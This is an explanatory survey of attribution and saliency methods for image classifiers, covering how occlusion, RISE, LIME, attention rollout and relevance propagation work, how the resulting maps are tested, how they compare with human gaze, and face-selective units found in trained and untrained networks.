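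The made-up dog classifier from the previous section shows how much these methods can differ. Its score is 3 · max(F, U) + B, where F stands for face, U for fur and B for background. The RISE and LIME results in the table are based on all eight combinations of visible and hidden cues, weighted equally.

| Region | Occlusion: fall in score when hidden | RISE: average score when visible | LIME: weight in the linear model |
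|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Fur | 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Background | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |

An occlusion map of this classifier would be bright only on the background, while RISE and LIME rank the face and fur above the background. The numbers are all correct for what they measure, but they are easy to misread. In RISE, a region with no influence would score 2.75, the average over all eight combinations, so a score of 3.25 is only 0.5 higher than that of an irrelevant region. LIME's linear model is 0.75 + 1.5F + 1.5U + B, which implies that hiding the face lowers the output by 1.5 points, but hiding it has no effect as long as the fur is visible.

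### The trouble with masked pictures

A classifier's training data probably didn't include pictures of dogs with grey squares over their heads. If its score falls when a square covers the face, the cause may be the missing face or the unfamiliarity of the altered picture. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to tests that alter pixels, and it applies to occlusion, RISE and LIME.

A mask's shape can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if only an oval piece of a photograph is visible on a plain canvas, a classifier may confidently label it a balloon. A mask cut to the exact outline of a dog's head has a similar flaw, since it hides the face but leaves the silhouette visible.

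Blurring a region instead of painting over it avoids sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues used blurring when they tested maps by adding pieces of a picture back one at a time. When they removed pieces, they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained.

Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes a version of LIME that uses inpainting but is otherwise unchanged. The pictures look more natural, but the result now depends on what the generative model paints. If it replaces the dog's face with another dog's face, the score will stay high. Similarly, the network in the previous section still detected a smile after a generative model had redrawn the mouth.

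Researchers can also mask the training pictures in the same way and train a new network on them, so that masked pictures are no longer unfamiliar. However, a new network trained on pictures with the faces masked will learn to use the fur. Its accuracy will show that fur is a good predictor of the breed, but not whether the original network used it.

None of these replacements is neutral, so a claim that a classifier needs the face is much more convincing if the score falls with several of them.

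### Maps for transformers

In a vision transformer, attention weights are not a reliable substitute for an attribution map. The model computes them on every run, and researchers often display the last-layer weights from the class token to each patch. These weights determine only how much of each patch's value vector the class token takes in. If two patches have the same value vector, all the weight on one can move to the other without changing the output, although the map would look completely different.

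In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could lead to equivalent predictions in networks that process text. The weights were also often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts the dispute that followed. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that such findings don't rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. Most of that dispute was about simple text classifiers with a single attention step, whereas a vision transformer has many layers, so the patches exchange information before the last layer.

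Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace this exchange back to the original patches. For each layer l, they average the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix A_l and mix it with the identity matrix I:

Â_l = 0.5 · A_l + 0.5 · I.

The identity matrix accounts for the fact that a transformer layer adds its result to what each vector already held, so a patch keeps some of its own information. They then multiply the matrices of all L layers,

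rollout = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1,

and the class token's row of the result is the map.

Suppose a transformer has two layers and two image patches, one showing a dog's face and the other a lawn. In the first layer, the face patch attends only to the lawn patch, while the lawn patch and the class token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to the face patch. A map of the last layer's weights would show 1 for the face and 0 for the lawn. But after the first layer, the vector at the face's position is half face and half lawn. Half of the class token's final content comes from that vector, so rollout gives 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to the class token itself.

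Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text network that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time to measure each word's importance. In the last layer, the correlation with these measurements was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller in a larger network that judged whether a text was positive or negative, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

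*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out a more basic limitation of rollout. Rollout's formula doesn't include the target label, so the map for "basset" is identical to the map for "lawn mower". It also can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it.

Their own method starts at the output with a relevance of 1 for the chosen label and passes it backwards through the network. In an ordinary layer with inputs x_j and weights w_ji, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

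R_j = Σ_i (x_j w_ji / Σ_j′ x_j′ w_j′i) · R_i.

The sums include only positive contributions, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. (Attention steps need an extra correction to keep it so.) The method then multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, that is, by how much the label's score would change with that weight. It discards negative products and averages over the heads:

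Ā_l = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇A_l ⊙ R_l).

The method then multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does. The map now depends on the label, but like Grad-CAM, it leaves out evidence against that label.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compares several of these maps by blacking out a picture's 196 patches one at a time, starting from either the most or the least important. If a map is good, the score should fall quickly when the most important patches go first and slowly when the least important do. The map's result is the difference between the two curves. On ImageNet, rollout got 0.27, a form of relevance propagation 0.34, and two methods that use gradients 0.37 and 0.38. The gap between rollout and the other methods was much larger in a task with only two labels, where rollout got 0.15 and the others 0.40 to 0.46.

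A method that works for one transformer may not work for another. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that rollout is undefined for designs such as Swin, which restrict attention to small windows. It also reports that Grad-CAM works on Swin but fails to locate the object in the picture when applied to EfficientViT-B2.

### How researchers test the maps

These methods are hard to check because nobody knows the correct map for a real network. One test is whether a map's brightest point falls on the labelled object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this measures agreement with people. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a map that correctly highlights the road will fail the test.

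In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't depend on human judgment. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and made the maps again. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then change beyond recognition. Some maps barely changed, including those from guided backpropagation, the method that had brought out the cat's stripes and eyes for Selvaraju and colleagues. It seems to highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned, and faces have many edges. Grad-CAM passed, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note, but it later highlighted their blind strip, so passing this check is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

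Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests based on removing and restoring pixels. In the deletion test, a program blacks out the pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the falling curve of the label's probability, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher is better. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet the results were:

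| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE ranked first in both tests, but it builds its maps by darkening pixels, which is nearly what the deletion test does. Both tests also have the problem of unnatural pictures.

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) avoided masks by joining four ordinary photographs into a mosaic, two from the target category and two from others. If a mosaic contains two tabby cats and two sports cars, a good map for "tabby" should be bright on the cats and dark on the cars. They compared eight methods on two networks using several such measures, and no method did well on all of them. The methods' ranking mostly changed from one set of pictures to another.

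In their mosaics of Bernese mountain dogs and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look alike, much more of the importance fell on the wrong dogs than fell on the wrong images in the mosaics of cats and cars. The maps may still be accurate, because if the classifier responds to features that both breeds have, an accurate map for one breed should also highlight the other. The test can't distinguish a bad map from a classifier that confuses the breeds, so Fresz and colleagues recommend always considering a map's score together with the classifier's accuracy.

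Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) conclude from their experiments in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* that existing tests don't compare saliency methods fairly, because each test has its own built-in assumptions. They also find that the maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationships between its categories, or the effect of modifying a picture.

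Some of the difficulty is mathematical, so better tests won't remove all of it. In 2024, Bilodeau and colleagues published impossibility theorems about attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is linear if, whenever one network's output is the sum of two others' outputs, the attributions for that network are the sums of the attributions for the other two. The theorems show that, for any complete and linear method and any sufficiently varied family of networks, using the attributions to answer some questions about a network's behaviour is no better than tossing a coin in the worst case.

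A network with one input shows why. Suppose the input has a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 1, whether the output is still rising at the actual value or falling from an earlier peak. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a slightly higher input would raise the output.

The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that typical maps are useless. They also don't cover every method. A plain gradient, which is not complete, answers this question exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding first what one wants to know about the network, then running it repeatedly on inputs altered to test that. For the basset, this would mean covering the face in several ways, with the fur visible and with the fur hidden, and recording the scores.

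### From one picture to a claim about the model

A map describes one photograph. The claim that a classifier recognises Chihuahuas by their faces is about all of them, and looking through hundreds of heatmaps is slow and invites people to remember the ones that fit. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, automate the job with what they call segment attribution tables. A separate model finds named segments in each photograph, such as "eyes" or "tail". For segment i, the program adds up the attributions A of the pixels inside it and divides by the number of those pixels, Z_i:

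ā_i = (1/Z_i) · Σ_xy M_i(x, y) · A(x, y),

where M_i is 1 inside the segment and 0 outside. It ranks the segments in each photograph by the size of ā_i, ignoring the sign, and averages the ranks over all the photographs.

Dividing by Z_i can reverse the ranking of two regions. Suppose the eyes cover 200 pixels with a total attribution of 2, and the body covers 20,000 pixels with a total of 40. The body is 20 times as important as the eyes by total attribution, but the eyes are five times as important as the body per pixel.

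Hinns and Martens applied this to 100 photographs of Chihuahuas and the convolutional network VGG16, with twelve possible segments. The eyes ranked first, followed by the nose and ears, under all six attribution methods. Depending on the method, the average rank was between 2.2 and 3.4 for the eyes and between 5.1 and 6.7 for the body. These rankings are better evidence than a single heatmap would be that attributions concentrate on Chihuahuas' faces.

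The ranking partly reflects the procedure, though. A part that the segmentation model doesn't find in a photograph automatically ranks last there. The model found eyes in 99 photographs but a muzzle in only seven, so the muzzle ended up near the bottom, even though its average rank in those seven was around 4. For zebras, ears ranked first and stripes only eighth, although the model found stripes more often than any other part. The network may depend on a zebra's ears, but it seems at least as likely that averaging per pixel favours small parts with strong edges, which would also favour a Chihuahua's eyes.

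The tables did well in a test where the right answer was known. Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark ranked last of the twelve segments when 10% of the zebra pictures were marked, second at 15%, and first at 25%. Accuracy was a much weaker sign that the network relied on the watermark. Even at 25%, its accuracy on pictures with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points.

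In that test, the watermark was present in every picture that went into the table. Maps are much worse at revealing a cue by its absence. Google PAIR trained a classifier on pictures in which half the cats had a watermark, and it then mistook many unmarked cats for dogs. Few of the maps for those mistakes highlighted the empty corner. (Some of the mistakes may have had other causes.)

Averaging over many photographs also doesn't help with a cue that has no location of its own. Another of Google PAIR's classifiers relied on the animal's colour, and its maps highlighted the animal's face and body. A segment table made from these maps could easily rank the head near the top, because the head is one of the places where the colour appears.

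## Whether attribution maps fall where people look

When people look at a photograph of a dog, they spend much of their time on its head, and a classifier's attribution map is often bright there too. Researchers have compared attribution maps with maps of human attention, picture by picture, and their results range from no correlation to a correlation of 0.71. Much of that range comes from differences in how they measured human attention, how they made the attribution maps, and which measure of agreement they used.

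### Measures of agreement

Most of these studies treat a map as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel. Pearson's correlation is 1 if two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the values, from dimmest to brightest. The Dice score keeps just the brightest part of each map and measures the overlap,

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

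where A and B are the two bright regions and |A| is the area of A. A face index divides the brightness inside the outline of a face by the brightness outside it.

These measures can give very different answers. Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions of equal size:

| Region | Share of people's gaze | Share of the attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 70% | 28% |
| Body | 15% | 26% |
| Lawn | 10% | 24% |
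| Sky | 5% | 22% |

The values in both columns have the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is 0.85, and the Dice score for the brightest quarter is 1. But the face index is 70/30 = 2.33 for the people and 28/72 = 0.39 for the network, whose map is almost flat.

Something similar happened with real models in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, which compared the attention weights of four captioning models with the gaze of 49 people. The two models that matched people best, by rank correlation, reached 81% to 89% of the agreement between one person and another. Yet their weights were spread over about 195 of the picture's 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The researchers suggest that a diffuse map may score well because it also covers the places where people looked briefly while exploring. (These were attention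 weights and not attribution maps, but the measure has the same weakness with either.)

Agreement between people is low, with a correlation of about 0.25 to 0.27 in that study, so researchers often report a network's score as a percentage of that agreement. They also need to account for a bias toward the middle of the picture. Photographers tend to put the subject there, and people tend to look there whatever the picture shows, so two maps can match even if neither has much to do with the subject.

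Even a perfect match between the two maps would show only that they highlight the same places, not whether the network needs the face. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* that dark areas also mean different things in the two maps. A convolutional network processes the whole picture, so a dark area in its attribution map is one that did not contribute to the score. People see sharply only where their eyes are pointing, but they can often tell what kind of scene it is before moving their eyes. A dark area in a fixation map may therefore have contributed a great deal to recognizing the scene. People may also look at a spot because they expect to find something there, and then find nothing.

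### Gaze and Grad-CAM on faces

Van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded the eye movements of 45 people looking at 420 photographs. The photographs covered twelve everyday categories, six of living things (such as dogs, birds and people) and six of nonliving things (such as cars, beds and houses). The researchers trained two convolutional networks, a standard ResNet18 and vNet, on the same categories. vNet's filters cover increasingly large areas from layer to layer, roughly as cells in the human visual system do.

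Grad-CAM's coarse grid allowed the network's map to peak at only a few positions. The researchers therefore divided each picture into 16 blocks and checked whether the peak fell in the same block as people's gaze during the first 150 milliseconds, which would happen 6.25% of the time by chance. ResNet18 matched people on 11.67% of the pictures and vNet on 17.14%. A third network, a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, matched their gaze least, although it classified more pictures correctly than people did (95.5% against 90.0%).

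vNet's advantage may come largely from the middle of the picture, since nearly all of people's average fixations fell in the central blocks and so did most of vNet's peaks. But both networks agreed with people more often on living things, and vNet did especially well on pictures of people and dogs. The researchers suspected that faces were the reason.

Their next study, *Guiding visual attention in deep convolutional neural networks* (van Dyck, Denzler and Gruber, 2022), measured attention to faces directly. It used the same twelve categories, with 30 test pictures of each. Two people outlined every human or animal face, and 133 of the 360 pictures had at least one. The network was AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet, with a new last layer for the twelve categories. For each picture with a face, the researchers computed a face index from people's fixation map and another from the network's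 Grad-CAM map.

They also tried to steer the network towards or away from the places where people look. They recorded people's gaze on another 360 pictures. For one set of networks, they blurred the regions people had mostly ignored, about 76% of the area, and trained on the result. For another set, they blurred the regions people had looked at, about 24%. They then tested all the networks on the ordinary test pictures.

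| | Accuracy | Median face index | Median correlation with people's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.8% | 2.74 | |
| Standard network | 88.3% | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Network trained with ignored regions blurred | 82.2% | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Network trained with fixated regions blurred | 81.1% | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The standard network was nearly as accurate as people, but its maps were far less concentrated on faces than people's gaze was. The paper does not specify whether the index compares total brightness or average brightness per pixel. If it compares totals, which seems more likely, about 73% of people's gaze fell on the face, compared with 37% of the standard network's map and 30% of the map of the network trained with fixated regions blurred.

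A share of 37% still indicates a preference for faces. If a face covers a tenth of the picture, a completely even map would have an index of only 0.11. Grad-CAM's blur pushes the index down. Suppose a network depends only on the face, which fills a square of two by two cells on the grid, each with a brightness of 1. If the twelve cells around it have half that brightness because the map is smooth, the index is 4/6, or 0.67, barely higher than the real network's 0.59. So the gap between 2.74 and 0.59 partly reflects the difference between an eye tracker and Grad-CAM.

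This objection is weaker for comparisons between the networks, because they share a design and the researchers made all the maps in the same way. Blurring the fixated regions during training shifted the maps away from faces, and it lowered accuracy only slightly more than blurring the other regions did. (The one-point gap between the two blurred conditions is statistically significant in the paper's results, but the researchers call it non-significant in the discussion.) The networks could evidently learn the categories almost as well from the parts people ignored as from the parts they looked at.

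That doesn't make faces useless to a classifier. The fixated regions took up a quarter of the area and were worth about as much to the network as the other three quarters, so people were looking at informative places. Half the categories were things like houses and balls, which have no faces, so the overall accuracy understates any loss on dogs and cats. And the researchers retrained little more than the last layer, while Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer. They acknowledge that this may be why blurring the ignored regions failed to make the maps more human. (Blurring the faces in ImageNet itself, which the next section describes, is a more direct test.)

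AlexNet also dates from 2012, and its face index tells us little about a vision transformer's.

The human fixation maps may also be a poor guide to what people use to recognize a picture. The maps came from pictures shown for a second and a half, but people's accuracy of 89.8% came from pictures shown off to one side for 150 milliseconds. That is hardly enough time to move one's eyes to the picture, let alone find the face in it, so people could name the category without looking straight at the face. Much of their gaze during the longer viewing may have had nothing to do with recognition, since faces draw the eye even when they're irrelevant to the task.

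### Other tasks and other maps

A much larger study seems to contradict these results. In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found significant overlap between people and networks' attribution maps, which they call "passive attention", in 79 experiments with 7,810 participants. Each picture counted as a separate experiment in each of three tasks, so the experiments covered only 25 pictures. In one task, people rated how recognisable small circular pieces of the picture were. In another, they judged whether a dot on the picture had moved. In the third, each person saw a dot and marked its position from memory, and the next person saw the dot at that marked position.

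The researchers added existing eye-tracking data from three more tasks. Correlations between the six human maps ranged from 0.14 to 0.86, so the researchers combined the maps into one per picture that captured as much as possible of what they had in common. They then compared this combined map with maps from a range of networks.

The best match, a correlation of 0.71, came from AlexNet with a smoothed form of guided backpropagation. The attribution method mattered more than the network. Methods based on guided backpropagation averaged 0.51, while Grad-CAM and two related methods averaged 0.27. This second average is close to the 0.24 that van Dyck and colleagues found for the standard AlexNet with Grad-CAM, so the two studies' results conflict much less than their conclusions do.

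Guided backpropagation's high scores are hard to interpret because the method seems to highlight edges whatever the network has learned, and people also look at places with a lot of detail. Its maps could therefore match where people look even if the network's output depended on something else. Another of the study's results fits this explanation. The attribution method accounted for 35.9% of the variation in agreement, while whether the network had trained on objects or on scenes accounted for only 1.5%.

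Langlois and colleagues went beyond correlations by darkening pictures according to a network's map and showing them to people for 200 milliseconds. People recognised a picture more easily when the map belonged to it than when it belonged to a different picture, and maps from guided backpropagation helped more than those from Grad-CAM. Networks also recognised a picture better when it was darkened according to the human map for that picture. So people and networks can both use the information in these regions. But a map made for a different picture is a weak control, because it will often hide the object. The comparison also doesn't show that either people or networks need these regions.

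The task people perform matters too. Müller and colleagues asked 25 people to sort 60 pictures into six categories under three sets of instructions. At first the participants simply pressed a key for the category while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Then they did it again while deliberately looking at the most relevant parts, and finally they drew an outline around the relevant area with a mouse. The researchers compared each result with Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-152 trained to classify scenes. They kept the brightest 5% of every map and calculated the Dice score:

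| What people did | Lighthouses and windmills | Offices and dining rooms | Deserts and wheat fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked while sorting | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Looked at relevant parts on purpose | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drew an outline | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

Two random patches of that size would score 0.05 on average, so the outlines for deserts and wheat fields match the network's about as well as chance. A lighthouse is a single object that stands out, and people's outlines of it mostly matched the network's, but it is much less obvious which part of a desert makes it a desert.

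The difference between kinds of picture disappeared under Pearson's correlation on the full maps. Every kind scored between 0.24 and 0.33 for gaze and between 0.52 and 0.55 for drawing. Anyone using only this measure would conclude that people and the network agree as well on deserts as on lighthouses.

Three of the office pictures included a person. Participants always looked at the person, while Grad-CAM highlighted a human face only once. The furniture may have been enough for the network to classify the pictures. Participants also included the people in their outlines, so they seem to have considered them relevant rather than looking at them only because faces attract attention.

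Instructions change people's gaze in other tasks as well. In a preliminary comparison in *HumanVQA* (2026), people who read a question before seeing the picture concentrated on the parts relevant to the question, while those who saw the picture first spread their gaze more widely. Models that write out an answer had concentrated maps, and models that match pictures with texts, such as CLIP, had diffuse ones. The comparison covered only how spread out the maps were, not whether they overlapped.

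*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* cites a 2025 finding by Yamamoto and colleagues that the attention weights of vision transformers resemble human gaze when the models are trained without labels, but not when the same design is trained on labelled categories. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) adds that agreement varies considerably between heads and layers. It also cites evidence that AlexNet, an older classifier, is closer to people than vision transformers are in its preference for living things.

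### When the face is the task

A network that identifies people from close-up portraits has to use something about the face or head, so the useful question is which parts it uses and whether people use the same ones.

In *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020) started with two versions of the VGG-16 network, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a large collection of faces. They retrained the last layer of each to recognise 101 people, or to tell men from women, from grey-scale photographs. All the networks reached more than 98% accuracy, but their attribution maps, made with a form of relevance propagation, differed. The networks first trained on ImageNet gave more weight to the hair, while those first trained on faces gave more to the eyes and nose.

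The researchers tested the maps by deleting the most relevant pixels, and accuracy fell towards chance. In three of the four kinds of network, accuracy fell significantly less when they deleted the pixels most relevant to a network with the other background. This is good evidence that the networks depended on different parts of the picture. It's also an example of two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy using different cues, even though the task was about faces.

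For 95 of the faces, the two kinds of network disagreed about which other person looked most similar. When researchers asked 46 people to choose between the two answers, the people preferred that of the face-trained networks 51.8% of the time. On individual faces, though, they had strong preferences, some for one kind of network's answer and some for the other's. People apparently go by the hair in some cases and by the facial features in others.

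In *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020) trained AlexNet to tell 17 actors apart and asked online workers to draw a box around each face's most recognisable feature. In 5,354 answers, the workers mostly chose the area around the eyes, whoever the actor was. The network's maps often highlighted the eyes too, but also forehead wrinkles and laugh lines, and sometimes one eye much more than the other. Even after subtracting what was common to all the actors, the researchers found no consistent match between the workers' choices and the network's maps.

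The difference may be smaller than it looks. The maps came from guided backpropagation, and wrinkles are edges, so the method might highlight them whether or not the network relied on them. The network only had to separate 17 people, and a distinctive forehead could be enough for that, while the workers had a lifetime of other faces to compare with. A box around the eyes records what people think they use to recognize a face, and Sun and colleagues ask whether people are right about this.

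### Training networks to agree with people

It may be possible to teach networks to use the parts of an image that people consider important. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks so that their built-in attention weights matched recorded human gaze. This made the networks more accurate at telling apart similar categories of object, but made little difference to recognising actions in videos.

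Later attempts relied on a game called ClickMe. A player marks the parts of a picture that seem most important for recognising the object, and the game reveals those parts to a neural network, which has to name the object as quickly as possible. The game produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. These maps record what people choose to mark, not where they look, and a player may learn to mark whatever helps the network. Clicktionary, an earlier version with two human players, avoids the second problem but covers only 200 pictures.

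Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared these human maps with gradient maps from 84 networks. On animals, people mostly marked parts of the face. On tools and other objects, they marked the parts that make the object usable, such as the blade of a shovel. The networks' maps included more of the background. DenseNet121 matched people best, reaching 38% of the agreement between two groups of people. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached 22%.

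As a control, the researchers averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map, bright in the middle, and compared it with people's map of each picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people's maps better than this average map did.

To raise the agreement, Fel and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises any difference between the two maps, a method they call harmonisation. In simplified notation, the loss is

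L = λ₁ · Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(h))⁺‖ + C + λ₂ · Σ_j θ_j².

Here g is the network's gradient map and h is people's map of the same picture. P_i makes a series of smaller, blurrier copies of each map, so the maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales a map to mean zero and standard deviation one, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance. C is the ordinary classification loss, the last term keeps the weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

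For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy improved by about 4%. Agreement was bound to rise because the training rewarded it directly. Whether the network now classifies differently matters more, and the researchers tested this separately. They measured how well people and networks could tell whether a picture contained an animal when only some of the pixels that Clicktionary players had identified as most important were visible. As more of these pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, while the ordinary transformer used the same pixels less efficiently. Harmonisation therefore seems to have made the network better able to recognise animals from only the parts people mark, including faces, but the experiment does not show that the network came to need those parts.

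The success of harmonisation also suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce this kind of agreement by itself. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests the same. In that study, the network that agreed best with people's ClickMe maps was a ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered to fool it, which captured about half the variance in those maps. Agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which the paper attributes to their use of other features, such as background textures. That explanation is plausible, but a correlation between maps can't establish it.

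ClickMe has since become a standard test of how humanlike a classifier is. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses it to test classifiers built on a separate image-compressing network. The researchers had to change how they computed the attribution map because gradients through the compressing network could otherwise have dominated it. So a ClickMe score depends on the attribution method as well as the classifier.

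### Models that predict gaze

Some heatmaps that look like attribution maps come from models that only predict where people will look. People call both kinds saliency maps, which makes them easier to confuse. Advertisers use the gaze predictions in place of eye-tracking studies, and social media companies have used them to crop pictures.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, tested six such models on gaze recordings from 27,384 people. Four were neural networks trained on recordings of human attention, and two were older programs that compute contrast. The score was the probability that a model ranks a place where someone looked above a place chosen at random, so 0.5 is chance. On news pictures that people viewed at home, the best model scored 0.692, while a map with only a bright spot in the middle scored 0.715. When Sirotkina corrected for people's general tendency to look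 at the centre, the bright-spot map fell to 0.502. The four networks then scored 0.534 to 0.543, close to the 0.547 scored by a map made from other viewers' gaze.

The networks had thus learned much about where people look, including their tendency to look at the middle of an image. A gaze-prediction model's map of the basset would probably be bright on the dog's face, because people look at faces. But gaze prediction doesn't involve the classifier, so the map would be the same whether the classifier used the face, the fur or the lawn.

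## Face detectors inside classifiers, and what happens when faces are hidden

Researchers test whether a network encodes faces by searching it for units that respond to them, and whether a classifier needs faces by hiding them and counting the extra mistakes. The results can seem contradictory, because researchers have found face detectors in many kinds of network, including some untrained ones, but hiding the human faces in ImageNet reduces classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

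### Units that respond to faces

The most famous of these detectors came from a network trained without labels. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained an autoencoder with a billion connections on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. An autoencoder learns to turn a picture into a code and then reproduce the picture from the code. The researchers then tested how well each unit's activity separated faces from everything else in 37,000 new pictures, 13,026 of which were faces. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

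That was a striking result at the time, but the unit was not a very good face detector. The best of 100,000 simple linear filters, sampled at random from the training pictures, reached 74%, so the nine-layer network added only about eight points. Seeing faces during training mattered. When Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network, the best unit reached only 72.5%. The original network also had units that responded to cat faces and human bodies.

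A classifier's labels influence which detectors it develops. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet's categories and the other on 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, online workers looked at the 60 picture regions that activated it most and named what the regions had in common. By the workers' descriptions, the 256 units in the scene network's last pooling layer included 15 for buildings, six for lamps and nine for people, although no training label had named any object. The same layer of the ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs, such as the body and legs.

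The scene network had more units for the objects that best distinguish one scene from another. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart, and at only 0.54 with how common it was. To find what was enough for the network to recognise a scene, Zhou and colleagues deleted objects from a picture one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network's label changed. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms.

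Zhou and colleagues point out that the parts of a face that matter for recognition might not be the ones with names and functions, which are the mouth, eyes and nose. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) accordingly separate the question of which filters contribute most to recognition from the question of which filters respond to named parts.

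### Face units without any training

Even an untrained network can contain face-selective units. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) filled AlexNet's filters with random numbers and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (counting each filter separately at each position) responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. At the threshold the researchers used, chance would account for a few dozen at most.

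The units responded much less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, and no more to scrambled faces than to ordinary objects. Scrambled faces keep local details such as eyes and patches of skin, so the units weren't responding to those details alone. Baek and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to detect faces from the activity of 465 face-selective units, and it did about as well as one that used the whole layer.

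Besides face-selective units, the researchers found units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including a flower called the gazania. Objects in these categories tended to have a simple, consistent layout. This is probably because a layer with tens of thousands of random pattern-matchers will contain some that happen to match a simple layout.

Studies disagree about how robust these units are. Baek and colleagues found that the units also preferred faces in four new sets of pictures. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, also found face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet, but the units' preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures. That set was in colour and had new objects as well as new faces, so it may have been a harder test.

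Either way, the units can't be there because faces help predict a label, since the network had never been given labels. Finding a face-selective unit in a trained classifier is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises anything by its face. In Baek and colleagues' experiment, the units became less selective for faces after ordinary ImageNet training, and more selective only when the researchers added extra pictures of faces.

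### Training on objects and training on faces

Detecting a face is also much easier than identifying whose it is. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise objects did poorly at recognising individual faces, and that networks trained on faces did poorly with objects. Networks trained on both tasks developed a separate system for each. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages were general-purpose and only the final ones were specific to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said they "didn't build anything face-ish" into the network.

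This separation depended on the training task. ImageNet classification doesn't require telling people apart, so there is no reason to expect a similar face system in a classifier trained on it.

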